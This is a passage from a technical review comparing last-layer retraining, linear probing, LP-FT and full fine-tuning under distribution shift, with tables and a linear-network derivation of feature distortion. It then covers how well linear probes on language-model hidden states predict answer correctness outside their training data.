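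Their explanation for Waterbirds is less complete. They point out that LaBonte and colleagues used the better-balanced validation set, which explains the 92.6% with balanced classes. But worst-group accuracy also rose from 72.6% to 77.4% when both parts of the data came from the training set, and their explanation doesn't cover that. The 77.4% is the best result from four ways of splitting the data, so some of the gain may be due to selection.

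On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the average accuracy over groups for 117,649 mixes of training data. They used a model in which each feature follows a normal distribution around a mean set by the label or the spurious feature. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes gave 91.8% or more.

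Many of those mixes are far from equal, so someone with few rare examples may not have to discard most of the common ones. Pan and colleagues also derive which change in the group proportions would raise accuracy fastest, as a guide to what data to collect next. The calculation requires an estimate of how well the features separate each attribute and assumes that the features are roughly normally distributed.

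### Refitting on the original training data

The examples used to refit the head need to be new to the network as well as better balanced. LaBonte and colleagues tested this by refitting heads with balanced classes on either the original training data or a held-out part of it. With the original data, worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training on all four benchmarks. On CivilComments it was 61.9%, compared with 77.9% with held-out data that had the same group proportions. Hill and colleagues always used held-out data for the new head, so their experiments could not show this difference.

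In 2025, Uselis and Oh reported gains from classifiers that were fitted only to the original training data but used features from an earlier layer. The gains seem to contradict the results above, but Hill and colleagues changed the data and kept the final features. Uselis and Oh measured their gains against a last layer refitted on the same training data, so the gains don't show that refitting the last layer helped. Uselis and Oh also relied on labelled validation images to choose the layer.

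Retraining the last layer on the original training data can help if group labels are available to balance the data. Kirichenko and colleagues drew equal groups from the training set and got 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% using held-out data. They then repeated the experiment after removing the rare groups from the extractor's training data and saving those examples for the last layer. The Waterbirds result hardly changed, at 89.9%, but CelebA rose to 89.0%, even though the extractor had never trained on a blond man. The memorisation described earlier probably explains the rise, since the last layer no longer learned from rare images that the extractor had already seen.

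Someone with only a few rare examples may therefore do better to use them for retraining the last layer than for training the extractor. But if removing them from the extractor's training data would make the correlation perfect, and the core feature is hard to learn, the extractor might never learn that feature, as happened with the cars and trucks.

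## Choosing between the last layer and the whole network

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups works because the misleading correlation is weaker in the new data, but such data are often unavailable. A clinic that adapts a pretrained network may have labelled images from its own scanner but none from the scanner it will buy next year, so it has to decide how much of the network to train using only in-distribution (ID) data.

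Unlike linear probing, full fine-tuning adapts the features to the task, which usually raises ID accuracy. Its effect on OOD accuracy depends mainly on how good the features already are and how much the new inputs differ from the training data.

### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods and a third, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which fits the last layer first and then trains every layer, starting from the fitted last layer. They used ID validation images to choose the learning rates, the penalties and when to stop, and used the OOD images only for testing.

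| Training data (ID) | Test data (OOD) | All layers | Last layer only | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photographs from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected much like CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | New subclasses | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | New subclasses | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
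| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | Average of V2, R, A and Sketch | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| **Average OOD accuracy, ten tests** | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| **Average ID accuracy, six tasks** | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on five of the six in-distribution tasks, but linear probing does better on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) is the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all ten out-of-distribution tests.

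The average gap depends heavily on three tests: DomainNet, where linear probing leads by 24.2 points, ImageNet-R (18.2) and ImageNet-A (17.9). Together they account for three quarters of linear probing's gains. On the other five tests where it does better, its lead is between 2.5 and 5.9 points. The three large gaps were all measured with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions from the web. The web contains many photographs, drawings and paintings, so CLIP's features probably suited the OOD images before any adaptation. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was also worse on the ID sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because there were only about 20,000 of them to train on.

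Full fine-tuning beats linear probing on only two tests, CIFAR-10.1 by 9.6 points and ImageNetV2 by 1.8 points. Both datasets closely resemble the ID data, so the gain in ID accuracy carries over. Full fine-tuning can also win under a large shift if the pretrained features are weak. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an extractor about 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning got 71% on the new subclasses and linear probing got 66%.

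Stopping earlier doesn't remove the problem. In a separate check, the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning were chosen using the OOD test accuracy itself, to give it the best possible chance. Its average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for linear probing with its penalty chosen the same way. The order changed only on the FMoW satellite images, where full fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%. There, choosing settings by accuracy on the ID validation images had led to the wrong ones.

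### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the OOD losses with a linear network that predicts vᵀBx. The matrix B turns d inputs into k features, and v is the head. For training examples (x_i, y_i), the squared loss and its gradient with respect to B are

L = Σ_i (vᵀBx_i − y_i)²

∇_B L = 2 Σ_i (vᵀBx_i − y_i) v x_iᵀ

Every term in the gradient ends in x_iᵀ, where x_i is a training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then x_iᵀu = 0 for every i, so training never changes Bu. The features therefore change only along directions that occur in the training data, and the head stops fitting the features along other directions, as explained for surgical fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

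Suppose, for example, that the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained extractor computes a single feature, b·x with b = (1, 1). With this feature, a head of v = 1 gives the right answer for every input. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1.

Fitting only the head gives v = 1. The model then correctly predicts 1 at (0, 1), an input unlike the training example.

Now train v and b together by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from v = 0. The rates of change are

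dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁

db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v

db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first rate by v gives the same result as multiplying the second by b₁, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when the network fits its example, which means vb₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ into v² − b₁² = −1 gives b₁⁴ − b₁² − 1 = 0, so b₁² = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The network ends with b₁ = 1.272 and v = 0.786. Because b₂ is still 1, it predicts 0.786 at (0, 1), which is 21% too low.

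The same calculation works for other starting points and learning rates:

| What is trained | Final b₁ | Final v | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, from v = 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Both, from v = 2 | 0.550 | 1.817 | 1 | 1.817 |
| Both, from v = 0, head learning ten times faster | 1.045 | 0.957 | 1 | 0.957 |
| Both, from the fitted head v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

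All five networks fit the training example perfectly, so we can't tell from ID accuracy which of them are distorted. In the last row, the error vb₁ − 1 is zero from the start, so every gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights. LP-FT is based on the same idea, that fine-tuning changes the features little if the head already fits the data.

### A lower bound on the OOD error

Kumar and colleagues prove that the problem is more general than this example. Let the true rule be y = v\*ᵀB\*x, and write w\* = B\*ᵀv\*, so that y = w\*·x. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained features B₀ and a head v₀. At every moment of training, its expected squared error on OOD data satisfies

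√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²| measures how far the starting head is from the right one.
- ε is an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and the true ones, after allowing for rotation.
- θ is the largest principal angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data. If any direction that the features use lies wholly within the training data, cos θ is zero.
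- Σ = E[xxᵀ], averaged over OOD inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is its smallest eigenvalue. It is positive only if the OOD inputs vary in every direction.

The proof assumes a linear network, squared loss, gradient flow and noiseless labels. B₀ and B\* must each have orthonormal rows, and the training inputs must span fewer than d − k dimensions.

The example above meets these conditions if we divide both the feature and the true rule by √2 and add a third input that neither of them uses. Then k = 1, ε = 0, ‖w\*‖ = 1, φ = 1 and cos θ = 0.707. If Σ is the identity matrix, the bound is 0.707 × 1/4 ≈ 0.18. Gradient flow ends with an error of 0.21, just above the bound, whereas linear probing has no error.

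The bound holds throughout training, which agrees with the early-stopping test. It also agrees with the exception for weak features, because the bracket becomes negative as ε grows and the bound then no longer rules anything out. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, linear probing cannot fit the training data exactly, while full fine-tuning can correct the features along the training directions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning then has the lower ID error.

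Real networks match the theory only partly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the OOD features still moved 89% as far, whereas in the linear theory features in unseen directions don't move at all. Starting from a trained head had a much clearer effect. Across five datasets, LP-FT moved the ID features 9 to about 1,100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

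*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the argument beyond linear networks, using an approximation in which a network's outputs respond linearly to small changes in its parameters. It gives two reasons why LP-FT changes features less. The fitted head already makes accurate predictions, so the errors that drive the gradient are small. Linear probing also makes the head's weights larger, so a small change in the features produces a large change in the scores.

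### When LP-FT only delays the distortion

LP-FT protects the features as long as the first head is close to the final one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that this fails if the task needs a feature that the extractor lacks. In the paper's experiment, the correct output is a sum of 21 terms of the form max(0, w·x). The pretrained network contains 20 of them and one nearly blank unit, which has to learn the missing term from 4,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

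Linear probing can't create the missing feature, so its test error stops falling well above the best achievable level. LP-FT does well for the first few epochs and then gets worse, ending with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. This happens because the head from the linear-probing stage gives the 20 old features the wrong weights to make up for the missing one. Once the missing feature appears during fine-tuning, the head has to change again, and the old features change with it.

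With two other methods, the network learned the new feature and kept the old ones, but needed more epochs. One gives the head a much higher learning rate than the extractor. The other, L2-SP, penalises the distance between the extractor's weights and their pretrained values. In the limit where the head learns infinitely faster than the extractor, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs, however many features the network already has. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and that the number of inputs is much larger than the square of the number of features.

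Both methods did worse than LP-FT on Living-17, where Kumar and colleagues tested them with real photographs:

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, head learning ten times faster | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with L2-SP | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Last layer only | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

The difference probably comes from what the network learned in pretraining. The Living-17 images come from ImageNet, and the extractor had already trained on ImageNet images without their labels, so it had little left to learn. LP-FT is therefore a good choice if the features are nearly complete, but it is less reliable if they lack something important.

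LP-FT can still be somewhat less accurate than linear probing on OOD data. With CLIP networks on Living-17, LP-FT scored 77.0% using a ResNet-50 and 86.1% using a vision transformer, while linear probing scored 78.6% and 87.6%.

### Limiting how far the features move

One can also limit the change directly, by adding a penalty on the movement of each image's features:

loss = cross-entropy + λ ‖r_new(x) − r_old(x)‖²

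Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested this on ImageNet with a CLIP vision transformer. CLIP needs no labelled images to classify, because it can turn the class names into a head with its text encoder. Another method in the comparison, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. The OOD column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2:

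| Method | ID | OOD | Similarity to original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based head, no training | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.40 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with the feature penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 1.00 |

The last column gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two extractors arrange the same set of images. It is 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale. The penalty gave the best ID and OOD accuracy in the table while hardly changing the arrangement by this measure. Morelli and colleagues' own method, which penalises features that were inactive in the original network, gets 64.6% OOD, so a simple penalty gives nearly all of the benefit here.

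Full fine-tuning gets 59.1% OOD accuracy in this table, but only 48.1% on the same four tests in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, which used the same kind of CLIP network. The likely reason is the starting head: Morelli and colleagues describe fine-tuning that builds on CLIP's text-based head, while Kumar and colleagues started from a random one. Training settings may also differ. If the head is the reason, part of the damage attributed to fine-tuning comes from starting with a random head, which CLIP users can easily avoid.

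### Evidence for changing the features

The advantage of frozen features shrinks or disappears when the task is unlike the pretraining data. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, CLIP's text-based head has a macro-F1 of 8.7 ID and 11.0 OOD. Morelli and colleagues report that full fine-tuning raises these to 47.2 and 35.6. The feature penalty raises the ID score by 0.9 but lowers the OOD score by 0.9, so holding the features in place no longer helps. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes similar gains from full fine-tuning on this kind of data, often more than 25 points ID and 20 OOD. These comparisons start from CLIP's text-based head, so training a new last layer on frozen features might have achieved part of the gain.

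Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, did include that comparison. They adapted pretrained ResNet-50s to three tasks and also tested them on corrupted versions of the ID test images:

| Task | Method | ID | OOD | Corrupted images | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer only | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 1.00 |
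| CIFAR-10 | All layers | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 69.2 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | Last layer only | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 1.00 |
| DomainNet | All layers | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 0.61 |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Last layer only | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 1.00 |
| Living-17 | All layers | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 0.78 |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 0.99 |

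On DomainNet and Living-17, the results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning has the best average OOD accuracy and is about five points ahead of both other methods on corrupted images. Trivedi and colleagues attribute this to how much the features had to change, which they judge from the CKA scores. But a low score shows only that the features changed, and full fine-tuning changed them most on DomainNet, where it did very badly. The ID results are better evidence that the CIFAR-10 features needed to change, because a new last layer alone scores four points lower than full fine-tuning.

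The CIFAR-10 results also show how much training details matter. Full fine-tuning beats linear probing by at least 3.5 points on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, the two datasets in the OOD average. Kumar and colleagues used the same type of pretrained network and found linear probing 2.7 points ahead on STL. A lead of two or three points in either study is therefore weak evidence about which method will do better elsewhere.

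Training the head differently before fine-tuning recovers much of the accuracy that LP-FT loses on corrupted images. Trivedi and colleagues used virtual adversarial training, which finds the small change in an image's features that would alter the prediction most and trains the head to resist it. Fine-tuning from that head got 74.4% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, level with full fine-tuning. Virtual adversarial training made little difference on the other two tasks.

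### Fine-tuning and shortcuts

Changing the features carries a further risk if the ID data contain a misleading correlation. Trivedi and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 image to a handwritten digit that usually matched its class. The label depended only on the CIFAR-10 image. They then tested the networks on STL images with random digits:

| Method | Digit matches in 95% of training images | 99% | 100% |
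|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| All layers | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| All layers, no pretraining | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The pretrained extractor could already recognise the objects, and the last layer used that ability even when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Full fine-tuning relied on the digit instead, although its accuracy was close to 98% or higher when the digits matched. LP-FT was the best method when the digit matched the label 95% of the time, but slightly worse than linear probing at 99% and 100%. Someone who suspects a near-perfect shortcut in the ID data therefore has a good reason to keep the pretrained features fixed.

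### Fine-tuned encoders in pathology

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning appears to come from microscope images of tissue. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten feature extractors to make them less sensitive to the scanner and the stain. All ten improved on a robustness index, which measures how far an image's nearest neighbours in feature space share its biology rather than its medical centre. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. When the 20 original and fine-tuned networks were ranked together, 8 of the 10 most robust were fine-tuned, but this is less informative than comparing each network before and after fine-tuning.

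The researchers clustered the features that one extractor, Phikon-v2, produced for lymph-node images. Before fine-tuning, the clusters partly matched the five medical centres (a score of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance) but not the presence of cancer (0.00). After fine-tuning, which used no images from those five centres, the scores were 0.01 for the centre and 0.67 for cancer.

These results don't contradict the results on the ten shifts, because almost every condition differs. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on labels for one task, from one distribution, while training a new head at the same time. Filiot and colleagues used no labels and aimed the tuning at the differences that cause the shift. They evaluated the extractors mostly by freezing them and fitting new classifiers or other small models on top, so these models didn't have to adjust to features that were still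 changing. In the terms of the distortion theory, their training covered the directions in which the new inputs differ. The same is true of the LAION-C check by Li and colleagues, where fine-tuning on the exact distortions greatly raised accuracy.

The measures also differ. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index describes how features are arranged, not accuracy at a new hospital. They also report a 43% gain in performance, but this figure comes from rankings. The average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose only from 54.9 to 56.6. Linear probing accuracy on small image tiles, averaged over the ten extractors, was 83.2% before fine-tuning and 83.3% after. Fine-tuning therefore made the features less dependent on the scanner without making them worse for ordinary tasks, which is useful but less than the 43% figure suggests.

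The study also gives a reason to change more than the last layer, even though a simple correction might seem sufficient because the scanner's effect on the final features looks like a nearly constant offset, much as in the blood-cell study. To see where the robustness arose, the researchers used features from each block of one extractor to search for the same piece of tissue across different scanners. The fine-tuned version reached the same search quality about eight blocks earlier than the original, so fine-tuning had changed much more than the output.

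### Mixing in broader data

A network can keep what it learned in pretraining without freezing layers. Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, compared seven ways of adapting networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when only one material mattered. Of the seven methods, including two that froze layers, only replay consistently stayed accurate on other materials. Replay mixes broad data into the training and uses a separate head for those data.

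Replay doesn't require the original training data. The pretrained network can label any varied collection of inputs with its own predictions, and the new network then learns to reproduce those predictions. Tompa and colleagues also found that the quality of the pretrained network and the training settings often mattered more than which of the seven methods was used. Their networks predict physical quantities, so the results may not apply to image classifiers.

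### A decision rule

The evidence supports the following order of work for someone with ID labels and a pretrained network:

1. Fit a new last layer on the frozen features and save the result. It is cheap, it serves as the starting head for LP-FT, and it is the version to use if there are very few labels. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning won on all 11 ID datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class, but could lose with very few. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, treat LP-FT as a method mainly for large labelled sets, and for small ones they add a third phase that fits a small, strongly regularised classifier to the tuned features.

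2. Train every layer from that head at a low learning rate, and use this network by default. LP-FT was best or level with the best on all ten of Kumar and colleagues' OOD tests. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also favours it when several participants each adapt a shared network to their own data. On DomainNet and Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues needed learning rates as low as 0.0000003 to 0.00001, and had to freeze the batch-normalisation parameters. With CLIP, a penalty on feature movement is a good addition.

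3. Go back to the network from step 1 if step 2 adds less than about one point of ID accuracy and the OOD inputs will be very different, or if the ID data may contain a near-perfect shortcut. The CLIP results on Living-17 support the first condition, since LP-FT gained 0.9 and 0.5 points ID there and lost 1.6 and 1.5 OOD. The experiment with handwritten digits supports the second.

4. Run full fine-tuning too, and compare its ID accuracy with that of the last layer alone. A lead of about four points or more suggests that the features lack something. Leads of this size occurred on CIFAR-10, on FMoW and with the weak extractor on Living-17, and in each case full fine-tuning won at least one OOD comparison. With smaller leads it won only on ImageNetV2. The threshold rests on a handful of datasets, so a large lead is a reason to try a faster head or L2-SP as well, not proof that full fine-tuning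 is safe.

5. If the cause of the shift is known in advance, such as a change of scanner, train the extractor to ignore it before fitting the last layer. The pathology results support this, although they measure accuracy at new hospitals only indirectly.

6. Label some OOD images as soon as any are available, and use them to choose among the saved networks. ID accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments it favoured full fine-tuning over the last layer on five of the six tasks, and on four of those five the last layer did better on most or all of the OOD tests. CIFAR-10 was the exception, with one win each.

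## Linear classifiers on the internal features of language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states, can serve as frozen features, just as an image's features can. A linear probe fitted to them can predict, for example, whether the model's answer to a question is correct. The probe runs alongside the model's own last layer, which still predicts the next token, and can flag answers that someone should check.

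To build such a probe, one asks the model many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, saves a hidden state h_i for each, and fits a logistic regression. With y_i = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, minimise

(1/N) Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−y_i(θ·h_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The vector θ is a direction in feature space, and θ·h + b is the score of an answer with hidden state h. A simpler method sets θ to the average hidden state of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones.

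Someone building a probe has four main choices:

- the layer, which is often the last one or one near the middle
- the token, such as the last token of the question (before the model has answered), the last token of the answer, or an average over the whole answer
- the training datasets, which can cover one kind of question or many
- the regularisation, meaning the penalty λ or anything else that keeps θ from fitting noise

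### How far probes fall outside their training data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, open models with about 8 and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on three datasets with short answers and three with long ones. Only the source of the 1,800 training examples varied, between the test dataset itself (ID) and four OOD alternatives.

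Their score is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. They rank the answers by the probe's score, reject the least reliable ones first, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve,

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0. They graded answer quality mainly with AlignScore, a program that estimates how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

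These are the results on short answers for SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states:

| Training data | Llama, middle layer | Llama, last layer | Gemma, middle layer | Gemma, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset (ID) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
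| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Stacey and colleagues list the settings in order of increasing shift, but the middle-layer scores don't follow that order. On average, a probe trained on medical questions (the third row) did worse on other questions than one trained on summaries, though this varied between test sets. For Llama, training on medical questions worked better for trivia (0.46, against 0.36 and 0.33 for summaries) but much worse for CoQA, a set of conversational questions (0.03, against 0.33 and 0.27). Whether two datasets share a task is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe trained on one will work on the other.

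The probability that the model gives to its own answer is a much simpler measure that needs no training, and it did better, scoring 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. On short answers, the only probe that beat it in any OOD setting also used this probability, and did so by 0.02 in one setting. The researchers then built a hybrid that relies less on the probe as the hidden state moves away from the training data. For Llama, the hybrid scored 0.61 with nine other datasets. In the other three OOD settings, where the shifts were larger, it scored 0.57, no better than the probability alone.

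On long answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less in both models, and the answer's probability was no better than chance. Some of this failure may come from the grading. When GPT-5 graded the answers for both training and testing, a Llama probe on PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, scored 0.69 in distribution and 0.31 and 0.46 in two out-of-distribution settings. The same probe scored −0.08 in distribution when AlignScore graded the test answers, so the two graders rate different long answers as good.

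### Layer, token and fitting method

Middle layers also transfer better than the last layer in this study, as they often do in vision models. Averaged over six language models and three datasets, the middle layer scored only slightly higher than the last on in-distribution tests (0.59 vs. 0.55), but much higher after training on a different task (0.20 vs. 0.05). One model, Qwen-2.5-3B, did best at a later layer. Averaging over the answer's tokens instead of using only the last one raised the score after training on a different task from 0.08 to 0.20, but the in-distribution score only from 0.57 to 0.59. In-distribution tests would therefore barely show the benefit of using a middle layer or averaging over tokens.

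Linear probes were sometimes much less robust than neural networks, depending on how the researchers fitted them:

| Probe on middle-layer features | ID | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact, with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
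| Linear, exact, after reducing the number of features | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

(These scores average Llama and Gemma over two short-answer datasets and one long-answer one. In a check with five runs of a neural probe on Llama, the different-task score had a standard deviation of 0.05, so small differences mean little.)

Stacey and colleagues don't explain the gap between the linear probes, but overfitting is the likely cause. Llama has 4,096 features per token and Gemma 3,584, so with only 1,800 examples an exact solution can match every training score, including the noise. Gradient descent usually stops well before it fits the data that closely. The partial recovery with a penalty or with fewer features fits this explanation. So does a result in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026), where regularising an exact linear method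 changed almost nothing when there were at least 280 training examples per feature.

### Transfer between question datasets

The most favourable evidence comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They applied the difference of means to the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained this classifier on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects. The table gives the area under the curve (AUROC), used earlier for the sepsis predictor, for their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Chance is 0.5.

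| Method | TriviaQA (ID) | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Classifier on the question's text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |

The probe was the best method in 22 of 24 comparisons across six models and the four OOD datasets other than GSM8K. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, no method did much better than chance. The classifier on the question's text, which uses features from a separate model, beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models but did worse on nearly all the new subjects. The probe therefore captured something about the model's knowledge that the wording of the question doesn't reveal.

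This may not hold for mathematics. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's. For mathematical problems, probes on the model's own states had no consistent advantage, so they may mostly detect how hard the problem is.

Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from seven datasets and three models. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but poorly to biology or mathematics. Training probes on six datasets didn't solve this problem when they were tested on the seventh. Both studies found transfer between factual questions and failure on mathematical word problems, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest.

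### Whether the probe learned topic or format

One explanation for the failures is that the probe learned a spurious feature of its training set. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting claims that the supplied text doesn't support. Llama-2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its answers to one task, writing prose from structured data, compared with 52% and 46% in the other two tasks. Flagging every answer from that task and no others gets an AUROC of 0.71, while published detectors get 0.70 to 0.75. A linear probe got 0.80 overall, but 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks and 0.51 on a different dataset.

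Probes for other properties degrade similarly. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the agreement between language-proficiency probes and the true grades fell from 0.587 in distribution to 0.379 out of distribution, apparently because the probes relied on the learners' language and topic.

The layer can determine whether a probe picks up such a cue. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so the probe ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that only detects whether the city and country belong together would produce this ranking.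 In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) controls for wording by training a second classifier on the wording alone and testing it on the same new dataset. It applies this control to truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 49% and the probes 97%, so wording can't explain that transfer. When both were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored 0%, and the probes scored 7% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned little besides the wording.

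Bhandari and colleagues tried to keep probes from using shortcuts, such as answer length, by changing the labels. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes, which were small neural networks, to predict whether that word was right. Each word followed correct and wrong answers equally often, so answer length alone could not predict the label. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA beat ordinary ones in five of six out-of-distribution tests. For Gemma-2-2B on HaluEval, another question set, they scored 0.74 and ordinary probes scored 0.65.

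But answer length is still available as a shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. Then "True" is right for short answers, and "False" for long ones, 70% of the time. A neural network can learn this rule from the answer's length and the added word. The two kinds of probe also use different tokens, which may also explain the gain.

A linear probe can't combine length and word in this way unless the model has already combined them, and the same is true of correctness and word. The linear probes' lower scores in this study are therefore weak evidence about ordinary correctness probes.

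### Whether there is a single direction

The other explanation is that the model has no single direction for correctness. Azizian and colleagues support it with the angles between their probes, most of which had a cosine similarity below 0.5. But features vary much more in some directions than in others, and differences between probes along the flat directions hardly affect their scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the similarity by the covariance Σ of the test features:

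similarity(θ_A, θ_B) = θ_AᵀΣθ_B / √(θ_AᵀΣθ_A × θ_BᵀΣθ_B)

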